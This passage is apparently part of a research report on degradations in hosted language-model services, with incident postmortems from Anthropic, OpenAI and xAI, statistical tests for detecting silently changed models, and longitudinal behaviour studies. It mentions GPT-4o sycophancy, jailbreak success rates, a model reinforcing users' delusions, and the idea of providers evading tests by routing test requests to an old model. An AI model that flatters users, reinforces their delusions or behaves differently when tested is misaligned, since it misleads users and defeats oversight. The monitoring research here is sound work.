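The team also ruled out several possible causes. It tested every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards and two months of changes to the prompts, and neither explained a decline. It reviewed more than 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model, and compared the exact tokens that different versions of the interface had sent. The only difference was two extra line breaks, which had no effect on performance.

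Meanwhile, users had been connecting more outside tools to Codex, which could have made their results worse even if OpenAI had changed nothing. Sottiaux concluded that shifts in behaviour over time had combined with the smaller faults. The report does not estimate how much each contributed to the decline, so the team could have missed a larger cause.

### Changes to the product around the model

In 2026 Anthropic received more complaints, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the product. Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

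On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Internal tests had shown that the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort. A message in the program explained the change, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default. It reversed the decision on 7 April.

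Anthropic made the second change, on 26 March, to save time and money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as it works, so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour's inactivity that copy is gone and the servers have to process everything again, so Anthropic decided to clear out the old reasoning once at that point. Because of a bug, the program also cleared it on every later turn. When a programmer resumed a session after a break of more than an hour, Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had chosen its approach, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Each deletion also forced the servers to process the text again, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits so quickly.

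The bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, tests of the whole program and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and released the fix on 10 April, 15 days after introducing the bug. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug if given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

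The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so on 16 April, the day of its release, Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests with different lines of the prompt removed to measure each line's effect. On one test, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction. Anthropic removed it on 20 April. The company promised to run a broad set of tests on every future change to the Claude Code prompt, to release riskier changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

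Some outside evidence is consistent with this account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort and discarded reasoning could both produce this pattern, but the audit cannot rule out other causes.

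In these cases the companies had approved the changes, or at least the code that contained the fault, but at xAI somebody bypassed the approval process. On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions on X, the social network. One user had asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The replies continued for a few hours, and people on X noticed them at once. The next day xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had circumvented the review process for prompts, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).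 xAI reversed it, promised extra checks to stop employees altering the prompt without review, and put its system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

### The cases compared

| Case | What changed | Time in service | First sign | Checks that missed it | Remedy |
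|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training: several changes combined | 4–5 days | Early use and user feedback | Offline tests, A/B test | Return to previous version; sycophancy tests |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Hours | Users on X | Prompt review, which somebody bypassed | Reversal; extra checks on edits |
| Claude, August 2025: misrouted requests | Routing, then load balancing | 30 days, longer on some platforms | User complaints | Benchmarks, safety tests, performance metrics | Routing fix; tests on production systems |
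| Claude, August 2025: stray characters | Server setting | 3–8 days, by model | User complaints | The same | Reversal; test for unexpected characters |
| Claude, August 2025: choice of tokens | Code for choosing tokens | About 10 days (Haiku 3.5), 18 (Opus 3) | User complaints | The same | Reversal; exact method |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Several small causes | Unclear | User complaints | Routine tests, staff use, product figures | Older hardware removed; better summaries |
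| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | Training: one reward | About 4 months | User complaints | Not stated | Personality and reward removed |
| Claude Code, 2026: lower effort | Default setting | 34 days | User complaints | None: tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted | Default restored |
| Claude Code, 2026: lost reasoning | Harness | 15 days | User complaints | Code review, automated tests, staff use | Bug fix |
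| Claude Code, 2026: brevity | System prompt | 4 days | Broader tests during the search | Several weeks of internal tests | Instruction removed; tests for every prompt change |

Users noticed most of these faults first, which shows that good scores before release are weak evidence that users have nothing to complain about. This does not prove that the companies' tests are bad, because faults that tests catch before release never lead to complaints and so are not in the table.

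How long each change stayed in service depended less on the kind of change than on how easy its effect was to recognise. Users can easily tell that a chatbot is broken when it answers a baseball question with a conspiracy theory, but when a coding agent is a little more forgetful than last week, they may equally suspect the task, the code or their own instructions. Anthropic began looking into the Claude Code reports in early March and at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

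### Where a dated record would have shortened the search

Anthropic's trouble in 2025 is the strongest case for keeping a record of changes. McAllister attributes the delay partly to the company having no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its infrastructure. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately connected the two because the change was routine. If the people reading complaints had had a dated list of every change, including routine ones, they would probably have looked at load balancing that day or the next.

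The list alone would not have given the engineers the answer, however. The load balancing change had only worsened a routing mistake that was already 24 days old, so they would still have needed to ask why spreading traffic differently made answers worse. Each entry would also have needed to record which models and chips the change touched, as well as its date, because two of the three faults arrived on about the same day and comparing those details was the way to tell them apart.

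Anthropic must have had most of this information somewhere, since it could reconstruct the dates afterwards, but it lacked a place where someone with a complaint could look up the changes. Some of the reconstructed dates also disagree. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, lists one bug as affecting Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, while the postmortem dates the faulty release to 25 August and its reversal to 4 September. This one-day discrepancy hardly matters for a fault that lasted ten days, but it would if the fault had lasted only an afternoon.

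The December 2024 workaround resembles a deferred defect in an aircraft's records. An entry for it could have named the symptom and the test to pass before anyone removed the workaround. The engineers would still have misdescribed the defect, because they did not yet know about the deeper bug. But when complaints began the same week they removed the workaround, the entry would have given them an obvious place to look.

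A record of changes would have helped with some of Claude Code's problems more than others. Anthropic knew when it had lowered the reasoning effort and had told its users. It kept the change for 34 days because it thought the compromise was reasonable, and a better record would not have changed its mind. The entry for the caching change would have looked harmless, because it would have described what the engineers intended, which was to clear old reasoning once. The entry's date might still have helped, since reports of forgetfulness began only after it. But the engineers' main difficulty was that they couldn't reproduce the fault on their own machines, which were running experiments that most users did not have. They needed a record of their own configuration to compare with the users'.

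The brevity instruction shows why such a record should include the full wording. It was introduced on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a log with only dates would not have shown whether the new model or the new prompt was responsible. Opus 4.6 also did worse with the instruction, although its weights were not new, which suggested that the prompt was the cause. Engineers could make that comparison only because they had the text and could remove lines from it. A commenter quoted by InfoQ made a similar point for customers, saying that Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with an older prompt and should at least have told users that the prompt was different.

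Dates can also show what a published explanation does not cover. At least one of the three Claude Code changes was in force on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April, but none was in force from 10 to 16 April. Anthropic's account therefore does not explain a problem that began on 12 April, unless the user still had a version of the program from before the fix.

In the Codex investigation, the team used old records mostly to rule out possible causes. OpenAI had kept earlier versions of the program, two months of prompts and the exact tokens sent to the model, so the team could test them all. Most of the causes it found would not have appeared in a list of changes. Sessions grew more dependent on summaries, users added tools, and some machines were slightly worse than others. To find these causes, the team needed to know the configuration behind each complaint, which the new feedback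 command provided.

OpenAI knew when the GPT-4o fault began because things had gone wrong within days of a single update. The most useful part of the record was a preserved baseline, since OpenAI could put the previous version back into service. A list of the combined changes identifies possible causes but not how much each contributed, and a week later OpenAI would still say only that each "may have played a part". A public entry would have helped users more, since they had no notice of the update. Explaining the goblins required records from further back. The launch date of GPT-5.1 was common knowledge, but the cause was a reward used in training an optional personality, which few people would think to include in a record of a deployed system.

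A log of approved changes would not have caught the Grok edit, because nobody had approved it, but the physical audit described in the previous section would have. If a program had hashed the prompt in use every few minutes and compared it with the approved one, xAI could have been alerted before 3:30 in the morning. The company could name the time of the change to within minutes, so its systems evidently kept some trace of the edit. Apparently nobody was checking that trace against the approved text, or nobody acted on the difference.

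### What the companies left out

Companies publish these accounts voluntarily, and the level of detail varies widely. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 postmortem that it does not usually share so much about its infrastructure. xAI did not disclose who the employee was or how they had altered the prompt, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, a DeepLearning.AI article. In May 2026 Sottiaux announced on X that OpenAI had found and fixed two issues that could explain a decline in GPT-5.5 in Codex over roughly the previous 48 hours. Editor J (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, notes that no postmortem followed and that OpenAI did not say whether the cause was infrastructure, routing or a prompt.

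Even a detailed report covers only what the company chose to investigate. Claude Code sometimes hands part of a job to Haiku, a cheaper model, and some Reddit users complained that it does this more often than people expect and shows it only in a detailed log. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report does not discuss this. One Reddit user also claimed that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ treats the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is slight, because making a model re-read its sources could improve the results whatever had gone wrong.

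Anthropic said in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. In March 2026 it nevertheless chose a faster default effort level that its own tests had shown to be slightly less intelligent. Both statements can be true if "model" means the weights, and users could still select high effort. But most users never changed the setting, so for them a deliberate decision made Claude Code worse. A commenter on Hacker News suspected that Anthropic's real motive for clearing old reasoning from idle sessions was to cut costs rather than delays. Anthropic mentioned both in its report, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

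### Complaints without a confirmed cause

Most complaints never get a postmortem. On 15 May 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the Codex team in a post on X (Altman, 2026) for taking complaints seriously even when it turns out that the user "got used to the current level of magic" and wants more. Users do get used to a model this way, but this is also a convenient explanation for a provider to believe. By 16 May, the same team had found two real faults.

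The GPT-5.5 complaints of that month show how little users can establish from outside. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users described ignored instructions, sloppy code and long waits. A reply said OpenAI had recently released a fix. One user asked when it was released and whether it was in the program or on the servers, but got no answer in the thread. Several people wrote that the problem was still there. Without a date and a description of the fix, they could not tell whether they had a different fault, had not yet received the fix, or were now noticing mistakes the model had always made.

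In *A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims*, the developer bisonbear (2026) compared two runs of the model on the same 21 programming tasks. The model solved 19 on 5 May and 18 on 18 May. The number of solutions that matched the intent of a human programmer's solution fell from 14 to 12, because four tasks got worse on this measure and two got better. If the model had not changed and each of those six tasks was equally likely to get better or worse, a result at least this bad would occur about a third of the time (22/64 ≈ 0.34). The average score for code quality rose slightly.

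The dates are a bigger problem than the size of the test. The two faults Sottiaux described affected roughly 14 to 16 May, and the developer's runs fell on either side of that period. The comparison therefore has almost no bearing on the decline that OpenAI confirmed. It might have shown a slower decline, but 21 tasks are too few for that.

Complaints about GPT-6 Astra followed the same course in September 2026. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes how praise for the new model turned within days into complaints that it had become stupid. Users writing in Chinese seemed to be worst affected, and many suspected that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. The report suggests a shortage of computing power or a deliberate limit as possible reasons but gives no evidence for either. On 15 September OpenAI released a new version of its ChatGPT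 and Codex app, and some users said it helped a little.

Routing faults occur, as Anthropic's case shows, and a provider could well send some traffic to a cheaper model when demand is high. Complaints also follow most launches, including some where only people's expectations have changed. The Astra reports fit both explanations. A modest improvement after an app update does not show which is right, because people who have just installed a fix tend to look for signs that it worked. 快科技 also links to a web page that gives the model three random challenges and tries to identify it from its habits in picking supposedly random numbers. This tests the suspicion about routing directly, but the article does not report the page's error rate.

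## Tests that detect whether a hosted model has been changed

Users who suspect that a provider has changed a model can ask it the same questions again, but language models normally vary their answers, so one different answer is weak evidence. A two-sample test compares many answers instead. Let P be the distribution of a service's answers to a fixed set of prompts in March, and Q the distribution in April. Nobody outside the company can see P or Q, but anyone can collect a sample of answers from each. The tester assumes that P = Q (the null hypothesis) and calculates how often chance alone would make the samples differ at least as much as they do. If that would happen less than, say, one time in 20, the tester rejects the assumption and concludes that something has changed.

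A useful test has to detect most real changes (that is, have high statistical power) and raise few false alarms. It also has to be cheap enough to run repeatedly, because a provider can change a model on any day.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the two-sample test to passages of text. The difficulty is that long answers almost never repeat. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so two 50-token answers to one prompt will usually differ even if the same model wrote both. Gao and colleagues therefore measured partial similarity. They lined up two answers and counted the positions where both had the same token. Then they calculated

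discrepancy = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q).

If the same model produced both samples, answers should be about as similar between the samples as within them, so the discrepancy should be close to zero.

In trials on models the researchers had altered themselves, with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It detected weights stored at 4 or 8 bits well, but 16-bit copies of 32-bit weights poorly. In the summer of 2024 the researchers ran it on 31 endpoints, each of which was one host's version of one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These comparisons show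 that some hosts were not serving quite what Meta had released, but not whether the hosts had changed anything since launch. Testing for changes since launch requires reference answers from the same endpoint at an earlier date.

The test is much weaker when only some requests go to the altered model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a comparison of existing methods, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a full-precision Llama model with answers from an 8-bit copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag the unaltered model. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 was a different kind of fault, but it never affected more than 16% of requests, so a test on a few hundred answers could well have missed it too.

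Other checks on text did no better in the comparison. Classifiers trained to tell the original models from their 8-bit copies were right about half the time, no better than guessing. On a general-knowledge benchmark, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. Cai and colleagues concluded that log probabilities were the best signal available from software, but their method compared the hosted model's log probabilities with those of a reference copy, which outsiders don't have for a closed model such as GPT-4.1.

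### The log probabilities of a single token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs no reference copy because it compares a service with its own past. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the most likely next tokens, usually between five and 20 of them. These values are far more informative than the chosen token alone. If an update lowered the probability of the most likely token from 82% to 77%, someone who saw only the text would need about 1,000 answers from before the update and 1,000 from after it to have a good chance of noticing. The token's log probability would fall from −0.20 to −0.26, which may be visible in a handful of replies.

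The obvious method is to record the numbers once and raise an alarm when they change, but this doesn't work, because log probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has touched the model. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers up, which changes the rounding. Successive requests may also go to different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the same prompt to GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, each log probability wandered around a steady average. (The random choice of words is not to blame, since the model computes these probabilities before it makes that choice.)

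The test compares average log probabilities because individual measurements are noisy. The prompt is the single letter "x", and the reply is limited to one token. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point. The shortest prompt is enough because fine-tuning or quantising a model usually alters most of its weights, and so has some effect on almost any answer.

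The tester sends the prompt N times in each of two periods and averages each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from a reply because it fell just outside the top 20, the tester fills the gap with the lowest value in that reply, since the true value cannot be higher. The test statistic S is the mean absolute gap between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|,

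where a_i and b_i are the averages for token i in the first and second periods, and n is the number of tokens. With three tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Average, first period | Average, second period | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | −0.26 | 0.06 |
| B | −2.10 | −1.95 | 0.15 |
| C | −3.50 | −3.62 | 0.12 |

The gaps add up to 0.33, so S = 0.33 / 3 = 0.11.

A permutation test helps judge whether 0.11 is larger than noise alone would be likely to produce. The tester pools all 2N replies, splits them at random into two groups of N, ignoring their dates, and recalculates S. The tester repeats this about a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one. If the model has not changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the real S should be similar to those from the random splits.

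Suppose each average in the table comes from ten replies. If single replies typically differ from their average by 0.02, the shuffled groups will give an S of around 0.02 and almost none will reach 0.11, so the tester can be confident that something has changed. If single replies typically differ by 0.3, nearly half of the shuffles will give 0.11 or more, and the same result is no evidence of a change.

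### How sensitive and how expensive

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered variants of each, 290 in all. The researchers produced some variants by training the model further on between one and 512 examples, and others by deleting some of the weights or adding random noise to them. They compared variants with originals, and originals with themselves as null tests.

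The detection score is the chance that a comparison with a variant gives a larger statistic than a null test does, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a quiz of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and model equality testing scored 0.670. The margins of error for tracking and the quiz overlap considerably, so we can't tell from their overall scores which is better. Tracking was more clearly better at detecting small changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the quiz could reliably detect a change only when one weight in 16 was deleted, and model equality testing only when half were.

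The methods differ much more in cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling once an hour for a year costs $0.14 with log probability tracking, $332 with the quiz and $146 with model equality testing. Each hourly sample is one reply per prompt, so collecting ten replies on each side of a suspected change takes 20 hours. An earlier project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

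All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. The benchmark used a very low learning rate, so some of these variants may have behaved almost exactly like the originals, and missing those would do little harm. But LoRA is popular because it can change a model's behaviour with few computing resources, and these results don't show that a tester would notice a small change made with it.

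### Four months of monitoring

The low price let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collect over 1.7 million replies.

A test that runs every hour needs a much stricter alarm threshold than one that runs once. At the usual rate of one false alarm in 20 tests, hourly tests of an unchanged endpoint would raise about 438 alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's 24 replies with the previous 24. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the table above had an S of 0.11, so it would not have counted however little S normally varied for that endpoint. The study therefore provides little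 evidence about small changes, although the method can detect them.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years of monitoring | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
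| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

At the overall rate, a developer could expect one large change to a typical endpoint about every 14 months. The differences between providers are less certain because most of the counts are small. No changes were seen in 1.8 endpoint-years for Hyperbolic, but the chance of that would be about one in five even if its endpoints changed at the average rate. The absence of changes in 6.9 endpoint-years for OpenAI is stronger evidence of a below-average rate. About six changes would be expected over that time at the average rate, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%.

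Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because hosts of such models supplied most of the endpoints in the study. Published weights stay the same, but a host decides how to run them and can replace them with others, so the finding is still useful to customers who might assume that an open-weight model won't change.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four providers about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

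### Tests that need only text

Most endpoints can't be monitored this way because they don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 164 (23%) did. In a table of providers' interfaces from March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among those that returned none, so outsiders could not have used log probability tracking on Claude in August 2025.

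*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so its answer usually stays the same even if a small update shifts the probabilities. But for some prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied and rounding noise decides between them. A model might answer one of these prompts with "Yes" half the time and "Sure" the other half. Almost any change to the weights will break the tie, and the model will then give only one of the two answers. The paper also proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable from prompts with a single most likely token and ever easier to detect from prompts with tied ones.

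A tester can find border inputs by trial and error alone, sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. To set the baseline, the tester sends five of these prompts 50 times each. Later checks need only three replies to each prompt. On an unchanged model, a prompt evenly split between two answers has a one in four chance of getting three identical replies, so this result on one prompt doesn't show that the model has changed. The chance that five such prompts all get three identical replies is about one in 1,000.

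On an extended version of TinyChange, this method reached a detection score of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. For the same money, the best text-only rival, a version of model equality testing, scored 0.61. The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for the model to reason first.

They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches an entry in the changelog of the host Together AI, which on 29 January redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer model with 14 billion. This is better evidence than anything in the 2025 study, because a provider's own record confirms the detected change. The eight changes work out at about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. But most of the endpoints were cheap, the rule for counting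 a change was different, and 23 days is a short period.

A customer may also want to know which model is answering. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Their test prompts the model to choose at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models pick some options more often than others, and those options differ from one model to another. Fifty answers to each of five prompts were enough to tell 16 current models apart almost every time, for less than five cents an audit.

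The web page for checking GPT-6 Astra that appeared in a Chinese news report relies on the same habit, but gives the model only three challenges. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, one answer to each of five prompts identified the right substitute from 15 candidates only 63% of the time, while ten answers to each did so 99.9% of the time. The page's verdicts are therefore probably wrong fairly often, unless its prompts are much better than those in the simulations.

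None of these tests is designed to check a setting such as reasoning effort. A relay can charge for high effort and request low effort from the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) test for this in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* by sending each puzzle twice, once at the effort the customer paid for and once at a lower one, in random order. If the relay treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one, so the probability that the higher-effort request gives the better answer seven times in a row is (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%. The test compares the service's answers with each other, so it needs no baseline from an earlier date.

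The method could certify 20 of 27 models when the provider was honest. Six of seven commercial relays failed certification for at least one model. A failure is weaker evidence than a pass, because more effort does not always produce noticeably better answers. The test would also have missed Anthropic's March 2026 cut to the default effort in Claude Code, because users who explicitly asked for high effort still got it.

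### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm from any of these methods shows that the output has changed, but not why. To measure how easily harmless changes cause alarms, Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and altered only the instructions or settings around it. A neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature was sometimes enough to cause an alarm. With such minor alterations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of its audits, but when the researchers asked for answers in lower case or in a particular data format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1%. These are false alarms for a customer who suspects fraud, but they are correct for someone keeping an as-maintained record, because the system prompt is part of the configuration. The record still needs an explanation of the change, which the test cannot provide.

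The size of an alarm also does not indicate how much the change matters. S gives equal weight to every token on the list, so a large S can come mostly from tokens that the model would hardly ever choose. An important change can also leave the first token unaffected. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop.

OpenAI has offered a more direct signal called system_fingerprint, a label that comes with each reply and is meant to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these labels between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings. Even model names that include a date, which are supposed to refer to fixed snapshots, each returned between 37 and 163 different labels. For every name, the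 most common label appeared in less than a fifth of the replies. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that this much variation defeats tests that treat a service's output as a direct stand-in for the model. Their study does not establish this, because it counted labels without comparing answers, and OpenAI has not explained exactly what the label covers. The 2025 field study found no large change on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The simplest explanation for both results is that OpenAI spreads requests over many slightly different configurations that give nearly the same output. If so, a new label is a poor reason to repeat a safety test. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring service that judges stability from the answers instead. The service combines evidence from successive samples before reporting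 a change, and publishes the results on a website.

A provider could probably hide a change by recognising test requests and sending them to the old model. An hourly request for one token after the letter "x", for example, is easy to recognise. Testers can vary their prompts and accounts, at some cost. At least one host already uses a hash of the weights as its version identifier. Such a hash would show whether the weights, though not other components, had changed if customers could be sure that the host was running the file it named. Cai and colleagues suggest running the model inside a sealed part of the chip that can prove which software and weights it has loaded. In their trial this reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%, but it works only if the provider agrees to install it.

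Providers can also obstruct monitoring unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began to reject requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens. This minimum would raise the yearly cost of tracking one of these models from $0.14 to at most about $1.70, which is still affordable. Contracts may be a greater obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they surveyed have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it, so an outsider who runs even the cheapest of these tests may risk losing access to the model.

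## Repeated tests of how hosted models behave over time

Researchers run the same tests on two dates to find out whether a changed service now refuses more questions or writes worse code. This takes more data than a statistical alarm does, and researchers can easily mistake chance or a fault in the experiment for a change in the model.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of this kind is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). OpenAI offered snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023, and the researchers gave the same questions to all four. They set the temperature to 0.1 so that the answers would vary little from run to run. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

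| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak prompt | Answered directly | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems | Code accepted as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
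| Questions answered by a search agent | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way, with its accuracy on prime numbers rising from 49.6% to 76.2%. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to 21 benchmarks at daily and monthly intervals, and according to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it reported were below 5%. The size of the drift evidently depended heavily on the task.

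Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey to measure how much its answers varied by chance. The two runs differed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of answers changed, so chance accounts for only a small part of that change.

The first version of the paper attracted wide attention for a more dramatic result, a fall in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that these readers had confused capability with behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in its long and expensive initial training, which the developer doesn't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more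 frequent, and it affects which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt.

All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version really checked the numbers. The March version, for example, listed possible divisors and then stated that none worked, without doing the divisions. The code test had a similar flaw. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as submitted, and Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

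Chen and colleagues answered both points in a later version of the paper, which is the source of the figures in the table. With the formatting marks removed, GPT-4's success rate on the programming problems rose from 52% to 70%, so its code had improved. They also added 500 composite numbers to the prime test, and the March version of GPT-4 still scored 84%. They read eight of its answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound.

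However, the 84% is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. About two thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in 5 or an even digit. A model that labelled those composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and two thirds of the composites right, which also comes to about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such easy numbers from their own test. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this rule, but the test can't distinguish a model using it from one doing the arithmetic.

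The criticism matters less for an as-maintained record than for the headlines. As Narayanan and Kapoor themselves pointed out, a change in behaviour can break a product just as a loss of capability can. In one test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 had to answer in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% of the time in June, mainly because it had started to capitalise the first letter. A program that expected a lower-case "yes" would have stopped working.

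### Later comparisons

The two snapshots from 2023 had different names, which anyone could see. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of results obtained under the same name, gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias for the model used in ChatGPT. The first set came from mid-August 2025, soon after GPT-5's launch, and the second from early October.

The test has 14 conversations of 20 turns each, about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and pseudoscience. Another model, Kimi K2, plays a troubled user. GPT-5 grades each reply for negative behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed.

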